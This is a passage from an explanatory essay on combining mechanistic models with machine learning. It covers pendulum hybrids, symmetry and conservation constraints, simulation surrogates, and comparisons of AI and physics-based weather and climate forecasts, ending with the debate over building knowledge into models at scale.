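where a′ is the speed of the swing. Researchers often call this a universal differential equation. Training goes as follows:

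1. Start with a trial φ and random weights for the network.
2. Solve the equation from the measured starting angle.
3. Compare the solution with the angles measured later in the swing.
4. Calculate how the error would change with φ and with each weight, adjust them all slightly, and repeat.

Kennedy and O'Hagan's δ corrects a model's output, whereas n corrects the forces that produce it. The designer can therefore use the same n for swings from a new starting angle. Similarly, some weather models combine equations for large-scale air motion with a network for smaller processes.

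The training data still limit what the learned term, n, can predict reliably. A pendulum released from 10 degrees never moves faster than 0.55 radians per second, but one released from 90 degrees reaches 4.4. If the designer trains n only on small swings, predicting the large one means extrapolating air resistance to eight times the speed, and the gravity term contains no information about air resistance.

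The network and the constant can also compensate for each other, as δ and θ can. Suppose friction is negligible and training gives φ = 5 instead of 9.81. The network then supplies the missing force, 4.81 sin a. Below 10 degrees this is almost indistinguishable from 4.81a, so the network may well learn 4.81a instead. The hybrid then fits all the timings and contains a gravity term of the correct form, but at 90 degrees it predicts about 2.17 seconds, which is less than halfway from the 2.01 seconds predicted without a mechanism to the correct 2.37.

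A common-sense remedy is to penalise the size of n, so that the known equation accounts for as much of the data as it can. For the frictionless pendulum this correctly gives φ = 9.81 and n = 0. But it fails when the known equation is incomplete. For the simple machine, the correction is smallest when the straight line fits the data best, which gives β = 0.565 for efforts up to 4. Li and Xiong likewise note that, in general, the constants that bring a model closest to the data need not be the physical ones.

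Better experiments may also help separate the constants from the network's learned corrections. *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) chooses each experiment to estimate the constants, then uses the same data to train the network. *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration* (2025) instead looks for two experiments at each stage, one for the constants and one for the network. For the pendulum, a single swing from 90 degrees would show that φ is wrong. Even so, *APIC* (2026) concludes that researchers haven't adequately addressed the separation problem. This counts against part of the plan for Big AI, because a parameter with a physical name may still be fitted to an unphysical value when a flexible network can compensate for the error.

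A variant of the method keeps the whole equation and lets a learned model vary its constants. *Breiman's two cultures* (Miller, Foti and Fox, 2021) describes an example for people with type 1 diabetes, who have to judge how much insulin to take. Existing simulators of how insulin, glucose and food interact in the body use fixed constants, but a person's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. Miller and colleagues used a small statistical model whose state drifts over time, and a neural network that converts that state into values for the simulator's constants. They fitted the combined model to records of glucose, meals and insulin doses.

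Purely data-driven models had sometimes predicted that a large dose of insulin would make glucose rise sharply, when insulin actually lowers it. This is probably because people take large doses with large meals, so the two occur together in the records, as asthma and intensive care did in the pneumonia records. The simulator prevents this mistake because its equations specify that insulin lowers glucose.

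Too much flexibility can undo the benefit of combining data with a mechanistic model. Miller and colleagues discuss a well-known hybrid that combined an epidemic equation with an adjustable infection rate to estimate how much lockdowns and school closures had slowed Covid. A later simulation study found that this model was too flexible to reliably separate the effects of several measures.

### Building in symmetries and conservation laws

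A team that doesn't know a system's equation may still know a rule the equation must obey. For example, a pendulum released 5 degrees to the left takes as long to swing as one released 5 degrees to the right. The period is therefore the same for angles a and −a, and the designer can guarantee that the model's predictions follow this rule by giving it a² instead of a as input.

The precise timings of small swings fitted both a straight line, which gave a period of 2.04 seconds at 90 degrees, and a curve that rises with the square of the angle, which gave 2.32. The symmetry, along with the assumption that the period changes smoothly, rules out the line, because a line that rises to the right would either fall on the left, which breaks the symmetry, or have a sharp corner at zero, which isn't smooth. The curve's prediction is 0.05 seconds too short, compared with 0.33 for the line.

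Networks can have symmetries of the same kind. Miller and colleagues mention convolutional networks, the usual design for images, which apply the same weights to every part of a picture. The network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Other designs have rotational symmetry, which is useful for molecules because rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy.

Conservation laws take a little more mathematics. Instead of predicting a pendulum's motion directly, a network can learn a single quantity H(a, p), its energy, where p is momentum. The designer then calculates the motion from

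da/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂a.

The rate at which H changes along this motion is

(∂H/∂a)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂a) = 0,

so the model conserves its energy whatever function the network has learned. A penalty in the loss can't guarantee this.

Guaranteed energy conservation doesn't make the model accurate, because energy is conserved for any learned H, including a wrong one. The interatomic potentials described earlier also conserve energy, since they calculate forces as the slope of an energy, but they still underestimated the forces far from equilibrium.

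Building in a rule that is only approximately true can also make a model less accurate. For example, friction slows a pendulum until it stops, and a network that must conserve energy can't reproduce this, no matter how many recordings the designer supplies. Researchers disagree about whether built-in rules are still worth having when data are very plentiful.

### Training on simulations

If a team has a mechanistic model that is accurate but slow, it can run the model many times and train a network on the results. The network becomes a surrogate, a fast approximation of the simulation. The steps are to draw settings pᵢ from a chosen range, run the simulation η on each, and train a network f to minimise

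Σ [f(pᵢ) − η(pᵢ)]².

The team can also train a model to do the reverse and infer the settings from the result. Metzcar and colleagues describe both uses in work on brain tumours. One model of tumour growth learned from 6,000 simulated tumours, far more than most hospitals could supply complete records for. Another infers from a patient's scan how the tumour has spread, a task that would take too long with the original equations.

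Simulation can avoid many of the problems of collected data because a team can choose its cases freely. If the pendulum's designer simulates swings from every angle up to 179 degrees, the network won't have to extrapolate to angles missing from its data. But the network also inherits every mistake in the simulation, and only real measurements can reveal those mistakes. If the designer simulates a million swings with the simplified equation, the network will perfectly pass a test on held-out simulations and predict 2.01 seconds for every swing. Metzcar and colleagues warn that synthetic data can also build faulty ideas about a disease into a model.

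The main reason to build a surrogate is speed, and claims about speed need care. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed studies that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 reported beating a standard numerical method. McGreivy and Hakim checked whether those 76 had followed two rules:

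- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
- Compare with a standard method that is efficient for the problem.

Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79%, broke at least one of the rules. Another two may have done so, and 14 made a fair comparison. Those 14 tended to report smaller gains.

The first rule matters because standard methods can also trade accuracy for speed. In a two-dimensional simulation, halving the resolution typically cuts the grid points to a quarter and the time steps to half, which reduces the work to an eighth. Halving it three times makes the simulation about 500 times faster without machine learning. If a study compares a rough network with a finely detailed simulation, the speedup it reports may be little more than what a coarser simulation would give.

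McGreivy and Hakim also repeated the comparisons from ten articles, using stronger standard methods. In nine, the stronger method was at least 100 times faster than the standard method in the article, and in seven it beat the machine-learning solver. The result may not carry over to complicated problems, because they mostly picked highly cited articles on simple shapes in one or two dimensions, which standard methods handle best. Even on these simple problems, the machine-learning method kept its advantage in three cases.

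McGreivy and Hakim left physics-informed networks out of their review because researchers already knew they were far slower than standard methods at solving an equation with given constants and starting conditions. The improvements of 2026 don't settle whether this is still true, because Andersen and Matsubara's table compares their network with other physics-informed networks and not with an ordinary solver, which can handle all four of their equations. McGreivy and Hakim are only a little more positive about inferring an equation's constants from measurements. They write that physics-informed networks have had some success there but don't seem to beat older grid-based methods.

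A fair comparison should also count the computation used for training. A surrogate that needs 6,000 simulations to train saves no computation until it has replaced more than 6,000 simulations. A hospital that uses the model for every scan or an engineer who tries thousands of designs can easily reach that number, but a scientist who wants a few dozen runs is unlikely to.

### Proposing candidates and checking them

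A surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate if a simulation checks its results. Coveney's group has searched for drugs this way. A data-driven model scores a large collection of molecules by how well they might bind to a protein. The group then simulates the most promising ones atom by atom, using the laws of physics to calculate how tightly each would bind. The group can add the results to the training data to improve the next round of proposals. Coveney and Highfield call this combination of learned predictions and physical checks a "virtuous circle".

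To see where the gains and losses arise, suppose that 100 molecules in a collection of a million bind well. The model passes its 10,000 top-ranked molecules to the simulation, including 60 of the 100 good binders. The simulation recognises 90% of the good binders it receives and wrongly accepts 2% of the other molecules.

| Stage | Good molecules | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 100 | 999,900 |
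| After the data-driven model | 60 | 9,940 |
| After the simulation | 54 | 199 |

About one in five of the final 253 molecules works, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole collection. The team runs 10,000 simulations instead of a million.

The simulation can reject bad proposals, but it can't recover the 40 good molecules that the model rejected. If the model was trained on near-copies of known drugs, as many binding models are, those 40 may be the most novel ones. The simulation also makes mistakes. Molecular motion is chaotic, so two simulations that start almost identically soon diverge, and a team has to average several runs of each molecule before relying on the result.

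Retraining the model on the simulation results introduces selection bias, because only molecules it already rated highly are simulated, just as a bank learns about repayment only from the loans it grants. A team can reduce this bias by also simulating a random sample of the molecules the model rejected. Simulating 1,000 of these each round would let the team estimate how the model's scores compare with the simulation results across the whole collection. The team would be unlikely to find any of the 40 missing molecules this way, since they are spread among 990,000.

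## Weather and climate: data-driven, physical and hybrid models compared

Meteorologists know most of the equations that govern the atmosphere, and they learn within days whether a forecast was right. Physical, data-driven and hybrid models now all forecast weather, so anyone can compare their errors on the same events.

Coveney and Highfield claimed in a January 2026 publication that AI does less well on weather than physics-based models, can't simulate the butterfly effect (the rapid growth of tiny errors), and can't forecast events beyond the scope of its training data. They thought AI was useful mainly for its speed. The first claim is wrong for most weather. The second is largely right, though it matters less than they suggest, and the third depends on what counts as beyond the training data.

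### How each kind of forecast works

A physical forecast starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. To make one, a forecasting centre combines new observations with its model's latest short-range forecast and gives more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. Suppose the model gives 20 °C for a grid square, with a typical error of 1 degree. A thermometer there reads 22 °C, but its typical error is 2 degrees because it stands at a single spot in a large square. If the centre weights each value by one over its squared error, the analysis is

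(20/1² + 22/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 20.4 °C.

Where there are no observations nearby, the analysis rests almost entirely on the model.

A computer then solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture step by step on a grid. The high-resolution version (HRES) of the IFS, the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres. Many clouds are smaller than that, so the model represents them with approximate formulas. ECMWF also runs the IFS as an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different states, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

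A data-driven model replaces the equations with a neural network f,

x(t + Δt) = f(x(t)),

where x is the state of the atmosphere and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. Feeding the output back in as the next input extends the forecast. Once trained, such a model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physical one.

The training data usually come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather on a grid of about 31 kilometres. ERA5 is a reanalysis. To make it, ECMWF ran one version of the IFS over past decades and combined its output with observations from those years, much as in the temperature example. ECMWF's own data-driven system, AIFS, also learns from more recent analyses. According to ECMWF, the second version of the AIFS ensemble trains on ERA5 for 1979–2022 and then on operational analyses for 2018–2024.

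Data-driven weather models therefore learn from both measurements and physics, and most also start each forecast from an analysis that a physical model helped to produce. Their scores measure how well one can forecast without solving the physical equations each time, but not how well one could forecast if those equations were unknown.

### Scores in 2026

AIFS began issuing single forecasts in February 2025 and ensemble forecasts that July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that it predicts most variables better than the IFS, typically with medium-range errors 5–15% smaller. For comparison, the November 2024 IFS upgrade improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several per cent and gave the IFS ensemble's upper-air forecasts their largest gain from a single upgrade since 2011.

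ECMWF found that the AIFS ensemble improved forecasts by up to 25%, but predicted temperature less accurately at a pressure of 100 hectopascals, roughly 16 kilometres up. After ECMWF upgraded AIFS and IFS in 2026, AIFS also predicted ocean waves better than the new IFS, according to AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS*.

Results for forecasts of tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are more mixed. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives scores for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September.

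| What is forecast | Data-driven system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most weather variables | AIFS | Errors typically 5–15% smaller than the IFS's |
| Rain and snow | AIFS | About 10% better than the IFS, a gain of half a day to a day |
| Cyclone position, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Best public model in the comparison, with five-day errors up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's |
| Cyclone intensity, 2026 | Google DeepMind | About as good as the official forecast |
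| Cyclone intensity, 2025 | AIFS | Generally larger errors than the IFS's |

The official forecast is hard to beat because forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult many models before issuing it and have used AI models since 2025. The 2026 comparison did not include the ECMWF models. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain of about a day.

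Some comparisons exaggerate the gap between data-driven and physical models by using a weak physical model. TechSpot reported that DeepMind's five-day position errors in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season averaged 165 nautical miles, against 360 for the GFS, the main American physical model. But the hurricane center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) ranks the GFS among the least skilful models that year. ECMWF's physical model came close to DeepMind's at four and five days.

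The main weakness of AIFS is that it predicts cyclones that are too weak. This is partly because its training data, ERA5, has a 31-kilometre grid, which blurs a cyclone's small, violent core. The original hurricane scale gave category 3 hurricanes a central pressure of 945 to 964 hPa, but their median in ERA5 is 987 hPa. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind's cyclone model had the best intensity forecasts for most periods in 2025, when the large global physical models were the least skilful. DeepMind trained it on records of observed storms as well as on reanalysis, which probably explains much of its advantage.

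In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a simple correction to AIFS's single forecasts. In tests on the 2025 season, it reduced their intensity error by a factor of three, according to Local 10. ECMWF had not yet extended the correction to the ensemble. The best intensity forecasts of the 2026 season came from HCCA, a method that combines several models' forecasts and corrects for their past biases, rather than from either kind of model alone.

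So Coveney and Highfield's general statement was already wrong for everyday weather when they submitted their article in October 2025, eight months after AIFS went into daily use. But average scores hardly depend on rare events, and forecasts matter most when the weather is extreme.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

A physical model can produce a category 5 cyclone without having been trained on one. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a data-driven model can do the same. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

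They used FourCastNet, an early data-driven weather model that takes relatively little compute to train, and made five versions of its training data from ERA5 for 1979–2015. They took a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics to indicate a cyclone of category 3 or higher. They trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, starting from different random weights. They then forecast the 20 storms from 2018–2023 that they classed as category 5 because their pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

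| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, with every strong cyclone kept | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones, also 25% | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific only | Many western Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Many North Atlantic storms well below 970 hPa |

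In 2023 Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. The researchers ran 255 forecasts of Lee with each version. When trained on the full data, the networks had Lee reach category 5 in nearly all forecasts, though about a day late. Without strong cyclones in training, every forecast had Lee weaken at first, and none had its pressure fall below 980 hPa in five days. When the researchers started forecasts from storms that were already strong, these networks predicted that the storms would weaken towards the intensities in the training data.

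The failure came from the choice of training cases, because the second and third versions had the same network, training procedure and amount of data. The usual tests did not reveal it, since the first three versions all predicted ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the category 5 storms about equally well. Reweighting could not have helped the third version, because its training data contained no strong cyclones.

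The last two rows of the table are more encouraging for data-driven models. Networks trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific did about as well as the fully trained ones on 3 of the 13 storms there. On the rest they still did much better than networks trained without any strong cyclones, so they had evidently learned something from storms in other oceans. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures were just as low, because those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water.

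Sun and colleagues also checked whether missing physics was to blame. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a cyclone should roughly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g the acceleration due to gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is what it takes to keep the air turning. Storms in ERA5 obey this balance, but within about 200 kilometres of the centre, FourCastNet's storms do not. The networks trained on all the data broke the law about as badly as those trained without strong cyclones, yet they forecast the storms much better. Their forecasts were physically inconsistent, but that inconsistency did not cause the failure on category 5 storms.

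The experiment covers one older model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect the same failure in other models because they learn in the same way, but repeating the test on a newer model would mean training it many times from scratch. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 cyclones without removing any training data. The two in operational use beat ECMWF's physical ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. But the storms they forecast were still about as intense as those in ERA5, even after further training on sharper analyses.

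### Record heat, cold and wind

Coveney and Highfield's third claim seemed to receive strong support in April 2026 from *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found the highest ERA5 temperature between 1979 and 2017 for each land grid square in each calendar month, then collected every case in 2020 that exceeded it. This gave 162,751 heat records. They also collected 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave counts many times because it covers many grid squares.

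Zhang and colleagues compared the physical model HRES with three data-driven models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. The data-driven models were mostly more accurate across all cases, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The data-driven models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

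Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026) that much of the difference came from what the models were trained to do. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that when HRES predicts a temperature 10 degrees above normal, the real temperature is equally likely to be 6, 8 or 10 above. The network learns to predict 8, with a mean squared error of 2.7, against 6.7 for HRES. But if only the 10-degree days break the record, HRES is exactly right on those days and the network is 2 degrees too low.

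To avoid this, Wessel and colleagues tested ensembles, which give a probability for each outcome. They compared two data-driven ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also tested a simple hybrid, an IFS ensemble with a statistical correction for the physical model's usual errors, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The second column gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none).

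| Ensemble | Improvement on the IFS in forecasting heat records three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. Much of the IFS ensemble's trouble was that its forecasts were too similar to one another. The statistical correction mostly fixed this, but the data-driven ensembles still gave better probabilities.

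Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. In one test, they raised every forecast by the same number of standard deviations before counting correct warnings and false alarms, which should help a model whose predictions are merely too cautious. HRES still did better. They also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on data for 2016–2021, a period that includes the test year. This version still did worse than HRES even though it had been trained on the test year's records, so missing examples alone can hardly explain the result.

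The training objective therefore probably accounts for much of the failure, at least for heat. The two studies don't isolate its effect, because they used different models and different years. Wessel and colleagues didn't test cold or wind, and their results don't rule out that data-driven models extrapolate poorly. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

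The results of both studies also depend on what counts as a record. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The result in the table uses the operational analyses, on which the two data-driven models had been further trained. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the models lost much of their advantage, and at some hours of the day the IFS predicted records better. They therefore also compared the forecasts with data from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS by 10% for records three days ahead and by 19% for records three and a half days ahead, and GenCast by 7% and 16%. These gains are smaller than those in the table but harder to attribute to the choice of reference data.

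### The missing butterfly effect

In many chaotic systems, small errors grow at a steady rate. If each halving of the error in the starting state adds a day of useful forecast, better measurements could in principle extend forecasts without limit. In the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster. The first halving might add a day, the next half a day and the next a quarter, so all the halvings together can never add more than two days. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and physical models reproduce it.

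Coveney and Highfield are right that data-driven models generally don't reproduce the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that errors grew steadily, whatever their initial size, in every network they trained on ERA5 or on the output of a physical climate model. They traced this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes.

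The evidence comes from Lorenz 96, a simple mathematical imitation of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. Networks of identical design were all trained to minimise squared error, but on different parts of the data. Networks that saw only the slow variables at every tenth time step forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. Networks that saw every variable at every step did show it, much like the real system, but their forecast errors were about seven times as large. Neither the network's design nor the squared-error objective can explain the difference, because both stayed the same.

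Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off in a real weather model. Its developers released four networks that predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously. With 24-hour steps, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days and small errors grew steadily. With 1-hour steps, small errors grew much more like they do in a physical model, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. The number of steps may explain part of the drop, since a two-day forecast takes 48 one-hour steps and each adds error, as in the orbit models.

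The team also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. Running a physical model backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing erase information, and trying to recover it makes tiny errors grow rapidly. Yet a network trained on ERA5 made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. It had apparently learned a system that is smoother than the real atmosphere and loses less information.

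The absence of the butterfly effect in data-driven models is weak evidence that they forecast worse than physical models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this absence helps to explain why data-driven forecasts are so good, because the networks learn how small processes affect large-scale weather on average without the rapid error growth that comes from simulating them. When starting errors are what the researchers call large, errors also grow in similar ways in both kinds of model. The missing effect could matter more for forecasts several weeks ahead and for climate simulations, which depend more on how uncertainty grows.

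### Joining a solver to a network

NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google introduced in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024), is the best-known hybrid. It calculates the change in the atmosphere as

dx/dt = Φ(x) + n(x).

Here Φ is a conventional solver for large-scale flow, and n is a neural network for processes smaller than a grid cell, such as clouds and rain. This applies the method of replacing one term to the atmosphere instead of the pendulum, with ERA5 as the training data.

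Kochkov and colleagues found that NeuralGCM's forecasts were competitive with those of data-driven models up to ten days ahead, and that its ensemble forecasts were competitive with ECMWF's up to fifteen days ahead. Given sea surface temperatures, it can also simulate decades of climate. With a grid spacing of 140 kilometres, it produces realistic numbers and paths of tropical cyclones. But when they used a coarser version to simulate the 40 years from 1980, only 22 of 37 runs remained stable for the full period.

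The built-in solver does preserve some physics. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared NeuralGCM's ensemble with three purely data-driven ones, AIFS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3. In the atmosphere, energy passes on balance from smaller to larger motions. NeuralGCM reproduced this transfer and the other three did not, although they had realistic total amounts of energy at each scale. Missing physics is a plausible explanation for this difference, but Chen and colleagues examined only forecasts from a single day in June 2021.

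NeuralGCM was worse at simulating how small errors grow. At scales of about 400 kilometres, the initial differences between its forecasts were less than a tenth as large as in the IFS ensemble, and they did not grow as they should. Chen and colleagues suggest the cause may be the coarse grid or the training, which ignored the finest waves because the solver filters them out to stay stable. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also list NeuralGCM among the models without a butterfly effect. A solver for the large-scale flow can't restore processes that are missing from both its grid and its training data.

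Hybrids can also work over much shorter periods. Coveney and Highfield cite NowcastNet, which combines equations of fluid flow with deep learning to predict near-term rain and has reportedly done better than traditional numerical models. But the systems with the best scores for general weather and cyclone position in 2026 have no physical solver, so hybrids haven't yet shown the clear lead you would expect from Coveney and Highfield's argument.

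### Rescaling the inputs for a warmer climate

Projecting climate change requires more extrapolation than forecasting next week's weather, because no reanalysis contains a climate several degrees warmer than today's. NeuralGCM's solver only partly helps. Kochkov and colleagues found that the model responded plausibly when they warmed the sea by 1 or 2 degrees, but not when they warmed it by 4. The equations for large-scale flow still held, but the learned part had to handle clouds and moisture outside its training range.

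Tom Beucler and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Climate-invariant machine learning* (2024). They wanted to use networks in a climate model to predict small-scale processes, such as the heating and drying of air by clouds. The obvious inputs are temperature and the amount of water vapour, but both move outside the training range as the climate warms. At sea level, air at 27 °C can hold about 22 grams of vapour per kilogram, and air at 31 °C about 28. A network trained only on air no warmer than 27 °C therefore has no data to support its prediction at 25 grams.

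Physics suggests a better input. Relative humidity is

RH = q / q_sat(T),

where q is the amount of vapour and q_sat(T) is the most that air at temperature T can hold. Air with 25 grams at 31 °C has a relative humidity of 89%, which is common in today's tropics. The researchers made similar changes to two other inputs. They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air, and divided the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface by how far the air near the surface is from saturation. These quantities change much less with the climate, so a prediction for a warmer world becomes closer to interpolation.

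Researchers trained neural networks on simulations of a cold climate and tested them on one 8 degrees warmer. The networks made large errors with the ordinary inputs, especially in the warm tropics. Rescaling the inputs kept them accurate, and the method worked in three different atmospheric models. The researchers needed enough physics to know which quantities stay in the same range as the climate warms, but they didn't need an equation for the clouds themselves. However, they measured accuracy one step at a time on stored simulations, and in a running climate model each small error would affect the next step.

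## Deciding how much mechanism to build in

Beucler's climate modellers needed only enough physics to choose better inputs, while other teams build whole equations into their models. For years, researchers have given opposite advice about how much mechanism a team should build in when it starts on a new problem, and both sides have evidence.

### Why more data might not be enough

Succi and Coveney base their case for theory on the statistics of complex systems. The random error in an average of N measurements usually shrinks as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of measurements halves the error. This requires the measurements to be independent and extreme values to be rare. In turbulence or a financial market, each event changes the conditions for the next, and extremes are far more common than under a bell curve.

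Succi and Coveney illustrate this with human heights. Suppose heights followed a Lorentz distribution centred on 1.75 metres, with a width of 10 centimetres. This distribution resembles a bell curve in the middle but has much fatter tails, so about 3% of people would be taller than 2.75 metres. Quantities that depend heavily on such extremes are hard to estimate. With N data points, Succi and Coveney expect the error to shrink roughly as N^(−1/q), where a larger q gives more weight to extremes. For q = 8, halving the error takes 2⁸, or 256, times as much data.

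They also argue that extra data often add little information. In a turbulent flow, the number of independent motions grows as R^(9/4), where the Reynolds number R measures how turbulent the flow is, while the volume grows as R³. The information per unit of volume therefore falls as R^(−3/4), so a 10,000-fold rise in R reduces it to a thousandth.

The argument about extremes is sound, but it applies to anything estimated from data, including the constants of a mechanistic model. Such a model helps with extremes only if its mechanism still holds there.

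Succi and Coveney also went too far in predicting where data could never suffice. They wrote that machine learning had "absolutely no chance" of calculating the electronic structure of molecules, because every problem is different and nobody would have enough solved examples. They had the most accurate calculations in mind. Researchers have since used a less accurate theory to generate millions of examples, and some of the interatomic potentials described earlier were trained on 118 million of them. Physics was essential to that work, but mainly for producing the training data.

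### The case for general methods

Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, summarised an article he had written with his Google colleagues Alon Halevy and Peter Norvig. They wanted researchers to stop aiming for elegant theories and use very large datasets. The article's abstract, which KDnuggets' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) reprints, is more cautious than the title. It concerns problems that involve people, such as understanding language, and tasks that many people already do, which leave plenty of noisy records. Translation is one such task, but choosing the dose of a drug that nobody has taken is not.

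In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), argued more broadly that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs. In his view, this helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method overtakes these programs by using more computation.

In 1997, a program that searched through huge numbers of moves beat the world chess champion, while most computer-chess researchers were trying to encode human understanding of the game. Programs that learned by playing against themselves had similar success at Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that designers should not build in even simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

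Chess and Go are unusual, however, because the programs had the exact rules, which are the mechanism of the game. The programs' designers discarded human strategy but kept the rules. A program could use them to generate as many games as it had time to play and determine with certainty who had won. More computation therefore produced more data, but a hospital can't use more computation to get data on more pneumonia patients.

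Sutton's computer vision example also weakens his conclusion. He notes that modern image networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are built-in symmetries.

AlphaFold 3 is a better example for his side. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, learned protein folding from fewer than 200,000 structures found by experiment, and its designers built a good deal of geometry into it, such as a guarantee that if the protein was rotated, the predicted structure rotated with it. AlphaFold 3 has no such guarantee. It starts from random atomic positions and removes the noise step by step, and its designers taught it about rotation by randomly rotating the training examples, a method called data augmentation. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AlphaFold 3 team found no benefit from built-in symmetry.

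Even so, AlphaFold 3 still has a good deal of biology built in. It compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives and keeps a record for every pair of the protein's building blocks. Some of its training examples were predictions by AlphaFold 2, so knowledge that designers had built into the older model reached the newer one through the data. AlphaFold 3 also left many ligands in binding sites that Masters and colleagues had destroyed, so dropping the geometry did not enable it to model the chemistry reliably.

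### Does built-in symmetry still pay at scale?

If Sutton is right, the benefit of built-in knowledge should fade as data and computation grow. Brehmer and colleagues tested this on 400,000 simulated scenes in which rigid objects fell and collided. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that had rotational symmetry built in, giving both the same number of arithmetic operations. The symmetric network had about half the error at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. It also needed less data, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers augmented the ordinary network's data and trained it for thousands of passes.

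According to the fitted formula, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. The practical advantage may be much smaller, because two networks with the same number of operations could differ tenfold in running time. The ordinary network also had some mechanics built in, because the researchers made both networks move each object as a rigid body, which improved the predictions substantially.

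Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a benefit that grew with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and forces. For each kind, the error fell roughly as C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation, so halving the error takes 2^(1/γ) times as much computation.

| What the network has built in | γ | Computation needed to halve the error |
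|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry | 0.14 | 132 times as much |
| Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 | 55 times |
| Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.26 | 15 times |
| More detailed geometric quantities that rotate correctly | 0.40 | 6 times |

The ranking was the same for training time as for operations. Neither data augmentation nor a penalty for breaking the symmetry improved γ for the network without symmetry. The four designs also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms they model together, so symmetry may not explain the whole difference. But adding more detailed geometry to the last design, with the rest unchanged, improved its γ too.

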